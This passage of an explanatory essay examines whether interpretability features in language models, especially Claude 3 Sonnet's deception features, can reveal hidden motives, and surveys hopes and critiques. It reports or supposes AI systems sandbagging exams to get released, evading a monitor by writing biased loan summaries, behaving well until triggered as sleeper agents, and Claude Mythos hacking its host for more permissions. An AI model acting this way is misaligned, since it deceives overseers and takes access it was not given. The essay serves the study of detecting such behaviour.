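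Safety training has a similar problem. Developers correct the faults they can see, so a model that finally behaves well may have no faults left, or only faults that don't show. Templeton and colleagues hoped that interpretability could be "a kind of 'test set for safety'" that would tell the two cases apart. According to Anthropic's announcement, the aim is to look for problems that remain after training has "ironed out all behaviors visible" from the model's inputs and outputs. In the CoinRun experiment, for example, somebody who could read the agent's goal would have known, before anyone moved the coin, that the agent was heading for the end of the level.

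Features are useful for checking a model's motives only if developers keep them out of training, as they would a test set. In *Situational Awareness*, an essay on the prospects of superhuman AI, Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) advises developers not to train models against their interpretability methods, since the models might learn to work around them. If a company penalised Claude whenever a deception feature fired, the feature's inactivity would no longer be good evidence of honesty.

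The features must also keep their meaning in situations unlike those in which researchers studied them. Templeton and colleagues say this is especially important if a developer wants to use the features in an affirmative safety case, an argument that a system is safe. They see two reasons for optimism.

The first was that features respond to images. The autoencoders were trained only on activations from text, so activations from a picture are, in the team's words, "dramatically off-distribution". But the Golden Gate Bridge feature fires on a photograph of the bridge, and the backdoor feature fires on pictures of hidden cameras. If a feature still works after a change that large, it might also work when a model behaves in some new way after release.

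The second was that many features respond both to discussion of a concept and to instances of it. The feature for security vulnerabilities fires on prose about vulnerabilities and also on code that contains one. This could help detect treacherous AI, because the training text contains plenty of discussion of machines that betray their makers but few, if any, real cases. If features generalise from discussion to instances, an autoencoder trained only on the discussion could still detect the first real case.

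The team called both observations very preliminary, and neither directly concerns deception. In both cases, the feature responds to something in the model's input, either a photograph of a bridge or vulnerable code. The equivalent for deception would be a feature that fires both on stories about liars and when the model itself is lying. Templeton and colleagues gave no example of one.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" outlines some claims that later research might support, such as that switching certain features on or off "provides high assurance" that Claude will not help anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its open questions include which features fire during jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) and whether features could show that finetuning had made bad behaviour more likely. A developer could use such results without knowing anything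 about the model's motives.

### OpenAI's version of the hope

OpenAI compared language models with cars. Engineers can judge whether a car is safe from the specifications of its parts, because they designed the parts. Nobody designs the parts of a neural network directly, so nobody can judge its safety the same way. Features might eventually make this possible by identifying the network's parts.

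In the short term, the company hoped to use features to monitor and steer its models, and said it planned to test this on its most advanced ones. In the long term, it hoped interpretability would increase people's trust in powerful models "by giving strong assurances about their behavior".

Assurance about a model's behaviour is different from knowledge of its motives, and a company might be able to rule out certain outputs without that knowledge. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention deception, power-seeking or goals, which fits what the team had found. OpenAI also acknowledges that it had no good way to check whether its interpretations of features were valid.

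### What people told the press

Anthropic's announcement got wide coverage, and its staff spoke more freely in interviews than in the paper. In *Time*'s *No One Truly Knows How AI Systems Work* (Perrigo, 2024), Chris Olah, who led the research, said that with a real understanding of these systems, people might be able to say whether models are safe "or whether they just appear safe", though this would require a lot of progress. In the same article, Amodei said the aim was to look inside the model, "like scanning the brain instead of interviewing someone". He thought the steering results suggested that Anthropic was starting to make progress towards an X-ray or MRI of a model.

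Both men were talking about more than spotting bad outputs. A model that only appears safe behaves well for the wrong reasons, so identifying one means learning something about its motives. But Olah said this would depend on much better understanding, and Amodei spoke only of a start.

Olah described a different hope to Kevin Roose of the *New York Times*, whose report also ran in the *Deccan Herald* as *AI's black boxes just got a little less mysterious* (2024). He was excited that features might help people have more productive discussions about controversial questions of AI risk, including bias, safety and autonomy.

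Roose also asked for an outside opinion from Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT who had reviewed a summary of the work. Andreas compared it to the basic biology that has helped doctors cure diseases. He said that understanding models would "let us recognise when things are about to go wrong" and build better tools to control them. His forecast is about the whole field, and a reader could accept it while doubting that anyone will ever read a goal from a feature.

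Some outlets were more confident than the people they quoted. GZERO Media's *Looking inside the black box* (2024) cited Andreas to support the hope that AI companies would "soon" have much more control over their models, although he had not said when. *Researchers Announce Breakthrough in AI Audit Capabilities* (2024), on the legal blog Data Privacy and Security Insider, said the steering results proved that features "directly shape the model's responses".

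The blog's claims about causation were worded much like Anthropic's own, but its headline is harder to defend. An audit would have to distinguish a model with a problem from one without, and Templeton and colleagues had not tried to do that. They wrote that they had found features that seemed plausibly useful for safety, but had not shown that any of them was.

### Aschenbrenner's lie detector

Aschenbrenner, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He was optimistic about reading models, though not necessarily because of the Claude features. He wrote that access to AI systems' internal reasoning should help people detect whether the systems are deceiving them or conspiring against them.

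But his optimism came mainly from "top-down" methods, which locate one kind of information in a model without explaining everything else. With these, he thought, researchers would be able to build something like an "AI lie detector" without fundamental breakthroughs. He considered the complete reverse-engineering of a superhuman model an "ambitious moonshot", perhaps as hard as reverse-engineering the human brain. The top-down work he cited included a method that finds a "truth direction" in a model's activations without labelled examples.

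In a footnote linking to Anthropic's 2023 paper on the one-layer model, Aschenbrenner calls sparse autoencoders "an incredibly helpful tool" but says they won't be enough alone. He worries that several features might all look like the one for truth. One might track what the model knows, another what a particular person would think, and another what the human raters want to hear, so an inspector could pick the wrong one.

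### Amodei's brain scan

Amodei went further than the other writers towards saying that people will be able to read goals. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, he describes a checkup that would be very likely to find a wide range of problems in a model, including "tendencies to lie or deceive" and power-seeking. Developers would use it as doctors use an MRI, scanning the model, treating it and then scanning it again.

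A tendency to seek power that persists across situations is close to a goal. It is closer than a tendency to lie, which the scan could detect without showing what the lies were for.

Amodei also thought the scan could provide evidence about whether AI systems deceive or seek power. He thought nobody had yet seen solid proof of either in truly real-world conditions, partly because nobody could catch a model "red-handed" in the middle of a deceitful thought. That left theoretical arguments, which some people found compelling and others laughable, and he said he could sympathise with both reactions. A reliable scan could settle the matter, much as Olah had hoped to settle arguments with features.

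Amodei said in the essay that he would "bet strongly" that interpretability would be a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. He feared this might be too slow, because he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

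His confidence came mostly from work newer than the 2024 features. He considered the "over 30 million" features in Claude 3 Sonnet a significant step, although most of them never fired on the test sample. He also thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more.

He singles out circuits, which are groups of features that show the steps in a model's reasoning, and an exercise in which teams of researchers looked for a flaw that colleagues had deliberately put into a model. Several teams found the flaw, and some of them used interpretability tools productively. The exercise tested the hope more directly than any steering experiment, because the teams had to discover something about the model that they did not already know.

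Amodei was more cautious in his advice to governments. He opposed requiring companies to scan their models at that stage, because the practice was so undeveloped that it was unclear what a law should specify. He preferred a rule that companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He also argued that limits on chip exports to China could give democracies a lead of a year or two, part of which they could use to get the scan working.

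### The hope in 2026

*The Story So Far* (2026), on the blog Astral Codex Ten, recalls an early period of enthusiasm when it seemed that researchers might solve all of alignment by tracing the circuits for moral reasoning. It says this enthusiasm gave way to confusion in 2024 and 2025, and that interest revived once researchers stopped expecting a single technique to do everything.

Some of this hope no longer depends on features. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, makes much the same case as Anthropic did in 2024. It argues that developers can't trust tests of a model's behaviour unless they can reliably detect deception, and that using the model's internal representations is a more promising way to detect it than watching its outputs. The argument covers lie detectors in general, so it could hold even if sparse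 autoencoders turned out to be a poor way to build one.

Anthropic still uses features, and its interpretability team's *Circuits Updates* (2026) for June call sparse autoencoders "a valuable tool". According to *The Story So Far*, the company also used features to investigate why its model Claude Mythos sometimes tried to hack the computer it was running on to give itself more permissions. This looks very much like a question about motive. The researchers found active features for security risks, unsafe patterns and persistence after failure. They hypothesised that the model was in some sense frustrated at having failed by legitimate means, and felt driven to desperate measures it knew were risky.

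This is the kind of explanation that features should provide if the hopeful view is right, and it came from a real model's unsteered behaviour. When the researchers then blocked the features for security risks and unsafe code, the model became more aggressive, apparently because those features had been restraining it.

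## The cautious and sceptical views of 2024

Templeton and colleagues, who found the deception features in Claude 3 Sonnet, were also among the first to warn against making too much of them. They did so in the introduction of their paper and again in several later sections. Outside critics mostly agreed with the warnings, but complained that the team had not shown the features to be useful for anything, while the publicity suggested otherwise.

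### Why the features were no cause for alarm

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) warns in its introduction that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. The Anthropic team expected Claude to know about lies because its training text contains stories of betrayal. Mowshowitz, in *I am the Golden Gate Bridge* (2024), thought the deception features had to exist, because people deceive each other constantly and a model that didn't represent deception would be bad at predicting what they write.

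The team concluded that the mere existence of the features shouldn't change anyone's view of how dangerous models are. Bayes' rule shows why. Suppose an inspector wants to know whether a model has a hidden hostile goal, and learns that it has a deception feature:

$$\frac{P(\text{goal}\mid\text{feature})}{P(\text{no goal}\mid\text{feature})}=\frac{P(\text{goal})}{P(\text{no goal})}\times\frac{P(\text{feature}\mid\text{goal})}{P(\text{feature}\mid\text{no goal})}$$

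If nearly every model trained on human fiction has such a feature, both probabilities in the last fraction are close to 1, and so is the fraction. An inspector who thought there was a 10% chance of a hidden goal should still think so after finding the feature.

The times at which a feature fires could tell the inspector more, because they might differ between a model with a hidden goal and one without. Templeton and colleagues said the existence of the features made this worth studying "at a minimum", and that a really satisfactory analysis would probably have to cover the circuits the features belong to. They wanted to know which features fire:

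- on the tokens that stand for Claude itself
- when somebody asks about Claude's goals and values
- when somebody asks about its subjective experience
- during jailbreaks
- in a version of Claude trained as a sleeper agent, which behaves normally until it meets a trigger

Their remaining questions, about weapons advice and finetuning, concern what the model does more than why.

The question about goals and values comes closest to the hope of reading a model's motives. The team could have tried to answer it with their existing tools, since they had already searched for the features that fire when a user asks Claude how it feels, but they would have had nothing to check the answer against. Researchers can check answers about sleeper agents, because the developers know what they trained the model to do, and researchers at Anthropic had already found linear probes that predict its harmful behaviour.

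As an example of a claim that future work might support, the team imagined discovering that Claude's self-identity draws on a wide range of fictional AIs, with "trace amounts" of identification with violent ones.

They also named two ways their methods could mislead them. An autoencoder might group fine-grained concepts about AI or dishonesty in a messy way, so that a different grouping would change the results. A feature might also have effects that nobody would guess from the texts that activate it. They had seen no evidence of either problem in May 2024, but by October, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) had found unexpected effects of this kind in features related to social bias.

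Mowshowitz and Aschenbrenner both warned that features may become less trustworthy once developers start acting on them. Mowshowitz noted that the team had left this danger out of its list of limitations.

### No way to check a feature

One limitation the team did list, that it could not directly measure how well the autoencoder works, affects almost everything else in the paper. Researchers can usually measure how well a machine-learning system does its job, but this autoencoder's job is to find the concepts that the model uses, and nobody has a correct list of those concepts to compare its features with. Reconstruction error and sparsity are only stand-ins for what the researchers want.

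The team had already tried a sparsity penalty based on tanh, a function that levels off for large inputs. It improved their numerical measures but made the features less interpretable, and they didn't know why. They wrote that they could study very scientifically how to lower an autoencoder's loss, but that it was unclear whether this was getting at "the fundamental thing we care about".

Templeton and colleagues published the original web version without an abstract, so readers met this admission only near the end. They included an abstract in the preprint they posted in May 2026, and in it they say they lack rigorous methods for checking whether the features "faithfully capture model computations". This is more cautious than the 2024 announcement, in which Anthropic called the features probably faithful.

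OpenAI said in its announcement that it was in the same position with GPT-4. Many of the model's features fired with no clear pattern, or sometimes fired on text unrelated to the concept they usually seemed to represent. Even after interpreting a feature correctly, researchers would still have to work out how the model computes it and what the later layers do with it.

### Casper's ten predictions

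The best-known criticism came from Stephen Casper, an MIT researcher who was writing a series of posts on whether interpretability is useful to engineers. On 5 May 2024, sixteen days before Anthropic released its paper, he published ten predictions about what it would contain. He scored them in *EIS XIII* (2024) on the day of the paper's release.

| What the paper might contain | Casper's probability | His verdict |
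|---|---|---|
| People look at the texts that activate a feature and judge whether they make sense together | 99% | Yes |
| Researchers pick features that look understandable, turn them up or down, and watch the output | 95% | Yes |
| A hand-picked example of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes |
| Finetuning by way of the features that beats the usual low-cost methods | 20% | No |
| A model that loses unforeseen harmful abilities when it runs through the autoencoder | 20% | No |
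| Finding and fixing a harmful behaviour that was in the autoencoder's training data | 25% | No |
| Finding and fixing a new fault that was not in that data | 5% | No |
| Using the autoencoder to flag anomalies, such as jailbreaks, by their high reconstruction error | 15% | No |
| Training the model to withstand disturbances to its features | 10% | No |
| Making arbitrary edits to the model, chosen without looking at the features first | 5% | No |

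For most of the last seven, Casper wanted the autoencoder to do at least as well as existing methods. He accepted the safety-relevant features as an example of a useful type of task, but not as a competitive way to find and fix a harmful behaviour.

Everything he had thought likely happened and everything he had thought unlikely did not. Even so, he wrote that the paper had fallen short of his expectations, and gave it a score of −0.74. Under his rule, an item with probability *p* earns 1 − *p* points if the paper does it and loses *p* points if it doesn't. The total is therefore the number of items achieved minus the sum of the probabilities:

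$$3-3.74=-0.74$$

Casper had expected between three and four items to happen on average, and three did. If the items were independent, his probabilities gave about a one in three chance that none of the last seven would happen, so the score is weak evidence that anything went wrong. His stronger point was that the missing items were the ones that would have given an engineer a reason to use the method.

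Casper called the experiments brilliant and thought it very possible that sparse autoencoders would give useful clues about models. He also praised a 2024 paper by Marks and colleagues, who used features to remove an unwanted signal from a classifier without labelled examples that distinguished it from the intended signal.

### Hand-picked examples

Casper described many of Anthropic's experiments as "streetlight demos", after the joke about a man who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because he can see there. The researchers first found a feature, then showed that turning it up did roughly what its label suggested. In a reply to a commenter, Casper said he would rather see them start with a fixed list of changes to a model, such as one from an earlier paper on model editing, and then try to make those changes using features.

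One of the paper's authors told Mowshowitz that they had not cherry-picked, and pointed to 3,000 random features that the team had published, 1,000 from each autoencoder. These help readers judge how interpretable a typical feature is, but are less useful for judging whether the steering results are typical. Of the five features listed under deception and power-seeking, the main text shows steered output from only one.

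Two months earlier, Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn, who co-wrote the paper, had defended the use of striking examples in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*. They argued that interpretability is too young a field to rely on standard measurements, and that researchers who rigorously measure the wrong number can look scientific and still learn nothing. Their example from their own work is the tanh penalty, which looked promising until somebody inspected the features.

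They suggest looking for patterns so complex that neither chance nor the instrument could have produced them. When Robert Hooke saw cells through a microscope in the seventeenth century, he didn't need error bars. His observation would have been just as sound if he had looked at hundreds of uninteresting things first and not reported them.

This is a good argument that some features reflect real structure in the model. The addition feature, which fires on functions that add only by calling another function, is hard to explain any other way. But a safety inspector needs to know how often a deception feature fails to fire when a model deceives, and how often it raises a false alarm. A few striking examples can't establish those rates. Measurement also came late in Olah and Jermyn's own history of the cell, where many decades passed between seeing cells and counting white blood cells in cancer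 research. They also admit that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself" in this kind of work.

A commenter on *EIS XIII* raised a more specific problem after looking at a feature for uncontrollable AI that threatens humanity. The feature should have activated more strongly on more relevant texts, but some of its weakest activations were on texts directly about AI risk, including a line of dialogue about machines programmed to "Destroy all technology other than their own". The commenter admitted to cherry-picking this example.

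If the pattern is common, the feature would be hard to use as an alarm. An alarm that goes off only when the feature is strongly active would miss relevant cases where it is weakly active. The commenter thought that zero looked like the only reasonable threshold, so any activation would raise the alarm. False activations would then raise it too, and in the paper's own checks on simpler features, weak activations matched the labels less well than strong ones.

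Aizi (2024), in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, was glad that the method worked on a production model and especially liked the feature for errors in code. But Aizi worried that naming features after the texts that activate them most strongly would give people a false sense of security. Casper made the related complaint that Anthropic's paper didn't discuss earlier work on "interpretability illusions", where part of a network appears to have a clear meaning only because of the examples people happened to look at.

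### Usefulness and scaling

Casper mainly demanded a practical task on which features beat other tools. One commenter asked why steering didn't count. Casper answered that researchers already had many ways to change a model's behaviour and that Anthropic hadn't compared steering with them. He conceded that a fair comparison would be difficult, because an autoencoder needs most of its resources before anybody uses it, but he didn't think this justified leaving the comparison out.

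Another commenter suggested that Anthropic could have clamped the sycophancy features and measured how the model's score changed on existing sycophancy benchmarks. This would have shown more about sycophancy than a single reply about stopping to smell the roses.

Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, thought that the critics and the authors were partly arguing about different things. As Mowshowitz quotes him, the point of the paper was to understand sparse autoencoders, show that they scale, and find meaningful abstract features. Nanda thought much of the hype came from people who had never heard of steering and were amazed that anyone could make a model talk obsessively about a bridge. Critics who dismissed the work as "steering with extra steps" were often responding to that audience. Nanda credited Anthropic with steering what was probably the largest model he had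 seen anyone steer, but considered this "a difference in degree not kind".

A commenter on *EIS XIII* added that independent researchers could run some of the missing tests themselves, but not the scaling experiment. This is a fair defence of Anthropic's choice of what to do first, though it leaves open whether the features could be used to detect a dishonest model.

John Pressman, also quoted by Mowshowitz, defended the method on different grounds. He argued that somebody who builds a steering direction from their own examples imposes their own concepts on the model, which may be fine for controlling it but reveals little about "what the model natively thinks". For reading motives, this matters more than which method steers better. However, his argument depends on the features being the model's own concepts, and the team had no rigorous way to check whether they were.

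Mowshowitz thought Casper was holding the paper to an unreasonable standard, since the authors had to publish at some point. He expected most of the missing achievements within a year. Traders on the forecasting site Manifold were more doubtful. In the market *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, they gave researchers a 16% chance of achieving eight of the ten by 26 May 2025 on a model roughly as good as Claude 3 Sonnet. Three were already done, so this required five of the remaining seven.

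Some members of Anthropic's team hoped to go through all of a model's features to test for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training to protect its own goals. One commenter on *EIS XIII* thought the tools would have to become far more powerful and exact before such a search could yield "more than a bit or two of evidence".

One bit of evidence doubles the odds, so two bits quadruple them. Two bits would raise an inspector's suspicion from 10% (odds of 1 to 9) to about 31% (odds of 4 to 9). That would be a good reason to investigate further, but not enough to certify a model as safe or condemn it.

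### The quarrel over publicity

Casper also objected to how Anthropic presented its research. He thought sentences such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models" claimed more than the team had shown. He wrote that peer review would normally catch this, but that Anthropic's interpretability team did not submit its work for it. The company also appeared to have arranged for a *New York Times* article to come out alongside the paper, though Casper acknowledged that the article discussed the limitations helpfully.

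He gave two examples of the harm this could do. Someone wrote in a viral post that the hard problem of interpretability was solved and that safe superintelligence was "100% coming". The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the British House of Lords that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem. Both claims predate the Claude 3 Sonnet paper, and the viral post was about Anthropic's work on the one-layer model.

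Several people thought it unfair to blame Anthropic for this. A commenter on *EIS XIII* noted that Olah had told the *New York Times* that there were "lots of other challenges ahead of us", and that Anthropic had admitted in the paper itself that it could not evaluate features. Nanda thought that the venture capital firm was lying to governments and that Anthropic's hype had not misled it. The programmer John Carmack, who had signed a letter to President Biden containing the same claim, later acknowledged that the claim was false.

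Casper accepted most of this and agreed that Olah and his colleagues were good at saying what remained to be done. He still thought that when the public gets the wrong idea, people should ask where it came from. Another commenter worried less about any one statement than about the general effect. Overrating interpretability is especially bad because it is supposed to detect subtle and dangerous failures.

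### What the missing tests meant

Neither the team nor Casper thought the paper had shown that any feature was "*actually* useful" for safety. The team left that question to future work.

Casper treated the lack of tests as evidence about the team's motives. He wrote that members of the team already knew about this criticism but kept publishing demonstrations, and he was beginning to wonder whether "safety washing" explained their agenda better than practical safety work did. Mowshowitz was confident that the researchers did care about safety, though he felt that the paper often put "the best possible foot forward".

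A missing test counts against a method only if people who believed in the method would probably have run the test by then. In May 2024, it was debatable whether enough time had passed. Anthropic had only just got its autoencoders working on a large model, which would explain the delay even if the features were very useful. Casper could reply that Marks and colleagues had managed a practical test on a much smaller model. One commenter proposed a reasonable deadline of a year, and said they would be more inclined to agree with Casper if Anthropic made no significant progress on evaluating its approach in that time.

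Anthropic began to publish such evaluations within months. In August 2024, three researchers who had worked on the Claude paper described ways to evaluate how interpretable features are, in informal updates that Anthropic compared to remarks at a lab meeting. In October, Anthropic published the steering study, which measured the effects of 29 features on standard tests of bias and ability. The company called the results mixed, and a preliminary comparison suggested that changing the prompt worked about as well.

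These studies are evidence against the suspicion that Anthropic was avoiding tests, but the October results gave some support to the doubts about usefulness. Neither study included an attempt to detect a dishonest model.

People on both sides kept working together. In January 2025, Casper and Nanda published a long review, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). Their co-authors included Jack Lindsey and Joshua Batson from the Claude 3 Sonnet paper, and Jeff Wu, who had worked on OpenAI's autoencoder for GPT-4.

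## Does a deception feature show a motive or only a concept?

People can't use a deception feature to catch a dishonest model until they know what it means when the feature fires. Of the features Templeton and colleagues describe, the one for biding time and hiding strength (34M/24580545) sounds most like a hidden motive, because a model that behaved well only until it was strong enough to rebel would be doing both.

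The texts that activate this feature most strongly are mostly about revenge and war. One reports someone's last words, which were to bide your time and never give up, and this is closer to perseverance than to deceit. An appendix adds lying low and pretending to be something you're not to the feature's description. Patience, weakness and pretence are different ideas, and a few lines of film dialogue don't show which of them the feature tracks.

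### Five explanations for one feature

The paper shows no conversation between Claude and a user in which the feature fired strongly, but it is easy to think of some in which it might.

| What Claude is doing | Who is biding their time | What Claude does with the idea |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising an article about a siege | A general in the article | Reports it |
| Writing the next chapter of a revenge novel | An invented character | Builds a plot around it |
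| Advising a user who seems to be plotting against a colleague | The user | Suspects it |
| Truthfully telling a user that it isn't concealing any abilities | Nobody, though the question is about Claude | Denies it |
| Failing a test on purpose so that its developers will release it | Claude | Acts on it |

Only the deliberate failure involves a hidden motive, and it is presumably by far the rarest. Suppose the feature fires in every conversation where Claude is hiding such a motive and in one in a thousand of the others. If Claude is hiding one in one conversation in a million, an alarm based on the feature would give about a thousand false alarms for each real case.

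The label doesn't help here, because it is based on texts like the siege and the novel. Neither the autoencoder's training text nor the example texts included conversations between a user and Claude, so nobody could have learned from the examples what the feature does when the subject is Claude itself. Templeton and colleagues counted this among the "superficial" limitations of their work because they could add such conversations later. Adding them would fix the training text, but an inspector would still have to tell the five cases apart.

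### Who the concept is about

A feature can fire when the text is about somebody other than the model. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt says that John wants to be alone right now, and Claude has to complete the sentence "John feels". The researchers looked for the features that did most to make Claude choose "sad" over "happy". One was for needing time alone, and the other was for sadness and fired on the words "John feels".

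The prompt doesn't mention sadness, so Claude must have inferred it. This gives some hope that features reveal more than the topic of a text. But the sadness is John's, so the feature doesn't show that Claude was sad. Likewise, a deception feature that fires while Claude reads about a swindler doesn't show that Claude intends to deceive anyone.

It is harder to tell a motive from a concept when the conversation is about Claude. When Templeton and colleagues asked Claude about itself, their list of active features included one for an AI that threatens humanity, one for first-person words and one for negation. These features fit both "I am a threat to humanity" and "I am not a threat to humanity". The list combines four questions, so the features may not have been active at the same time. The team suggested that Claude might similarly use features for emotions when telling a user that it has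 none.

Researchers have made some progress on connecting concepts to the right subject. Chalmers describes a method by Feng and colleagues for finding what a model represents about people in a short text. One probe identifies names and another identifies countries. A third, the binding probe, matches each name to its country, producing statements such as "Greg lives in Italy". This works because the activations for things that belong together share values in one part of activation space.

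Chalmers suggests combining binding probes with sparse autoencoders, though he thinks much work remains. If this worked, an inspector could check whether the model had connected "biding time" with the general, the user or itself, which would rule out the first three explanations in the table. The check would not distinguish an honest denial from a real plot, because both are about Claude.

### Whether the feature affects the answer

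A feature can also fire without much affecting what the model writes. On the prompts about John and Kobe Bryant, the correlation between how strongly a feature fired and its effect on the answer was only 0.12. The correlation between a feature's attribution and its effect was about 0.81.

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that a straight-line relationship accounts for. By that measure, strength accounts for about 1% of the variation in the features' effects, and attribution for about 66%.

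On the Bryant prompt, only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effects, compared with eight of the ten features with the highest attribution. On the John prompt, several of the most active features marked the start of the text. Excluding those, the second and third most active features were for "be" in phrases like "want to be" and for the word "alone".

At a given point in a text, doubling a feature's strength doubles its attribution. But strength is an unreliable way to compare the influence of different features, because the model's later layers respond much more to some directions than to others. A "biding time" feature at the top of a list sorted by strength could have almost no influence on the answer. It might be one of the most influential features even if it ranked 97th, as the California feature did on the Bryant prompt.

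Attribution results depend on which alternative word the researcher picks for the comparison. With other alternatives on the Bryant prompt, the method found general features for trivia questions and geographical locations. On some other prompts, it found mainly features for the wording of the input or for the output. The researchers suspected that the interesting steps in those cases happened before or after the middle layer, the only one their autoencoder covered. Low attribution is therefore weak evidence that a concept played no part.

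High attribution is useful evidence that a concept mattered to a model's answer, but it does not show whether the model was hiding something. Suppose a user asks Claude whether it is hiding any abilities, and it answers "No". A feature for hiding could push the model towards "No" by the same amount whether the answer is true or false, because Claude would need the concept either way, to understand the question and truthfully deny the charge or to keep the secret.

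### Concepts, propositions and attitudes

Chalmers's distinction between concepts, propositions and attitudes explains why the inspector cannot tell whether Claude has a deceptive goal. Even if the inspector knew that Claude was representing the proposition "Claude is hiding its abilities", they would not know whether Claude believed it, was supposing it for the sake of argument, or was aiming to make it true, and only the last of these attitudes is a goal.

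Chalmers's simplest example of a system with a goal is a thermostat that represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. Someone who could read only those two numbers inside the device would not know which was the measurement and which was the target without seeing how the device uses each one. The goal is 70 because the device runs the heating until the measurement reaches 70, and does not change the target to match the measurement.

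Philosophers have proposed many theories of how an internal state comes to be about something, and Chalmers finds that most rely on information, use or both. A state represents cats on an information theory if it reliably occurs when cats are around, and on a use theory if it leads to behaviour directed at cats. Labelling a feature from the texts that activate it most strongly is an information test, and steering is a use test. Both help to show what the feature is about.

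A test for goals has to be more demanding than a test for concepts. Chalmers gives a classic rule that a system desires something, roughly, when it acts in ways that would bring that thing about if its beliefs were true. To apply this to the "biding time" feature, an inspector would need to know what Claude believes about its situation and what it does in response, and no single feature could show both.

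Chalmers also has doubts about the sycophancy feature. He thinks sycophancy looks more like a character trait than a concept, because a person can be sycophantic without having the idea of sycophancy. He describes the feature as active when the model is being sycophantic, but Templeton and colleagues didn't show this. In their examples, the feature fires on other people's flattery, and Claude flattered people only when they clamped the feature. An inspector would want to know whether it also fires when Claude flatters someone without this intervention.

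He allows that some features may stand for more than concepts. One might encode the proposition that a piece of code is unsafe, and another might encode an attitude, such as the model's own uncertainty. But he rules out a separate feature for every proposition. This is plausible, because a model that represented a thousand people and a thousand towns would need a million features just to cover who might live where. It would need far fewer if it had features for the people and the towns and some way to combine them.

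The philosopher David Lewis raised this puzzle about people in 1974. He imagined someone who knew every physical fact about a man named Karl and had to work out from them what Karl believed and desired. AI developers are almost in that position, since they can record nearly everything that a network computes. But they lack an accepted theory of which facts about the network would make something a goal.

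Some critics object that AI systems have no minds, and so have no beliefs or desires. Chalmers replies that looking for beliefs and desires doesn't require the system to have a mind. A thermostat has a goal in a sense that helps predict what it will do, and an inspector only needs to find goals in that sense.

Goals are easier to find in language agents, which are programs that are built around a language model and store their beliefs and plans as English sentences. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that such agents can have beliefs and desires according to a wide range of philosophical accounts, partly because their designers meant the sentences to work the way beliefs and desires do in people. On this view, the sentence "find a cheaper flight" is a goal because of how the program uses it. Claude 3 Sonnet, answering a question in a chat, has no labelled place for its goals. Even a written goal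 can mislead, because the reasoning that models write out is often an inaccurate account of how they reached an answer.

### Why the team wanted circuits

Tracing the wires in a thermostat shows what each number does. The equivalent in a language model is tracing a circuit, including the connections between its features. For the "biding time" feature, a circuit would show what made it fire, perhaps the word "siege" in an article or the model's own representation of being tested. It would also show what the feature then affected, perhaps a sentence of the summary or a deliberately wrong answer.

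The Bryant example partly does this, because its features correspond to steps in working out the answer. But the researchers measured each feature's effect on the final word and did not trace the connections between the Bryant and Lakers features, or between the Lakers and California features.

Templeton and colleagues wrote that extracting features would not be enough for this, and named several obstacles. One is attention, which a transformer uses to move information from earlier tokens to later ones. They expected attention to contain many overlapping patterns, as activations do, and had no method for separating them. This matters for working out which character is hiding something, because a character's name and the description of what the character is doing are usually on different tokens.

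Another obstacle is interference. Because features share the same space, a network's weights can appear to connect two unrelated features. The team increasingly worried that this would make circuits hard to read, which was one reason they relied on attribution. They also warned that if later layers supplied part of a feature, nobody could interpret it properly from the middle of the model.

Other researchers had already begun to trace circuits of features in smaller models. A complete circuit for one answer would be much better evidence of a motive than a feature is. It might even show that Claude gave a wrong answer because it expected a correct one to delay its release, but it wouldn't show whether Claude would do the same thing another time.

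### A habit, a role or a goal

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* applies a classification from research on animals to this problem. An opossum fools predators by playing dead on instinct, whereas a poker player bluffs to change what an opponent believes. A dog that whines at the door and then goes out to play may have learned that whining gets the door open, or it may want its owner to think that it needs the toilet. If it keeps whining even when its owner is obviously sceptical, it is probably acting out of habit.

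The same doubt arises about AI systems. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications, using artificial data that rewarded it for favouring some nationalities. A monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the other countries more critically, which the monitor didn't catch. It might have been concealing its reasons deliberately, or it might have picked up a habit of writing harshly about certain people. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* considers the habit more likely because the training was so narrow. If so, a feature for hiding might never have fired, even though the model fooled its monitor.

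An inspector could give Claude something like the test for the dog. Suppose Claude fails an exam after being told that a low score will get it released. The inspector could then tell it that a high score will get it released, or that the score doesn't matter. If the failures and the "biding time" feature appeared and disappeared together as the incentive changed, this would be fairly good evidence of a plan. If Claude failed whatever the incentive, it might just have found the exam hard.

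These tests are harder to interpret with language models than with animals. People know roughly what a dog wants, so they can work out what it believes from what it does. A language model's goals and beliefs are both uncertain, and many combinations of them would explain the same action. Changing the prompt can also change what the model believes, or lead it to play a part. For example, a model that reads about a scheming AI that fails exams may take this as a cue to act like one. It would then be doing something close to writing fiction about a character with its own name.

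### Might there be no deception feature to find?

So far, the argument has relied on the assumption that a deceiving model would have at least some feature that fires when it deceives. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* questions this. Some states seem to have a simple counterpart inside a model. For example, researchers have found a direction that reliably makes models refuse requests. But intending to deceive might depend on many simpler states, or the model might represent it in several different ways. It might also arise from the network as a whole, with no part that corresponds to it.

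The essay illustrates that last possibility with an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A visitor who has seen all the parts of a campus asks where the university is, not realising that the university is the way those parts are organised. Somebody who searches a network for its intention to deceive could be making the same mistake.

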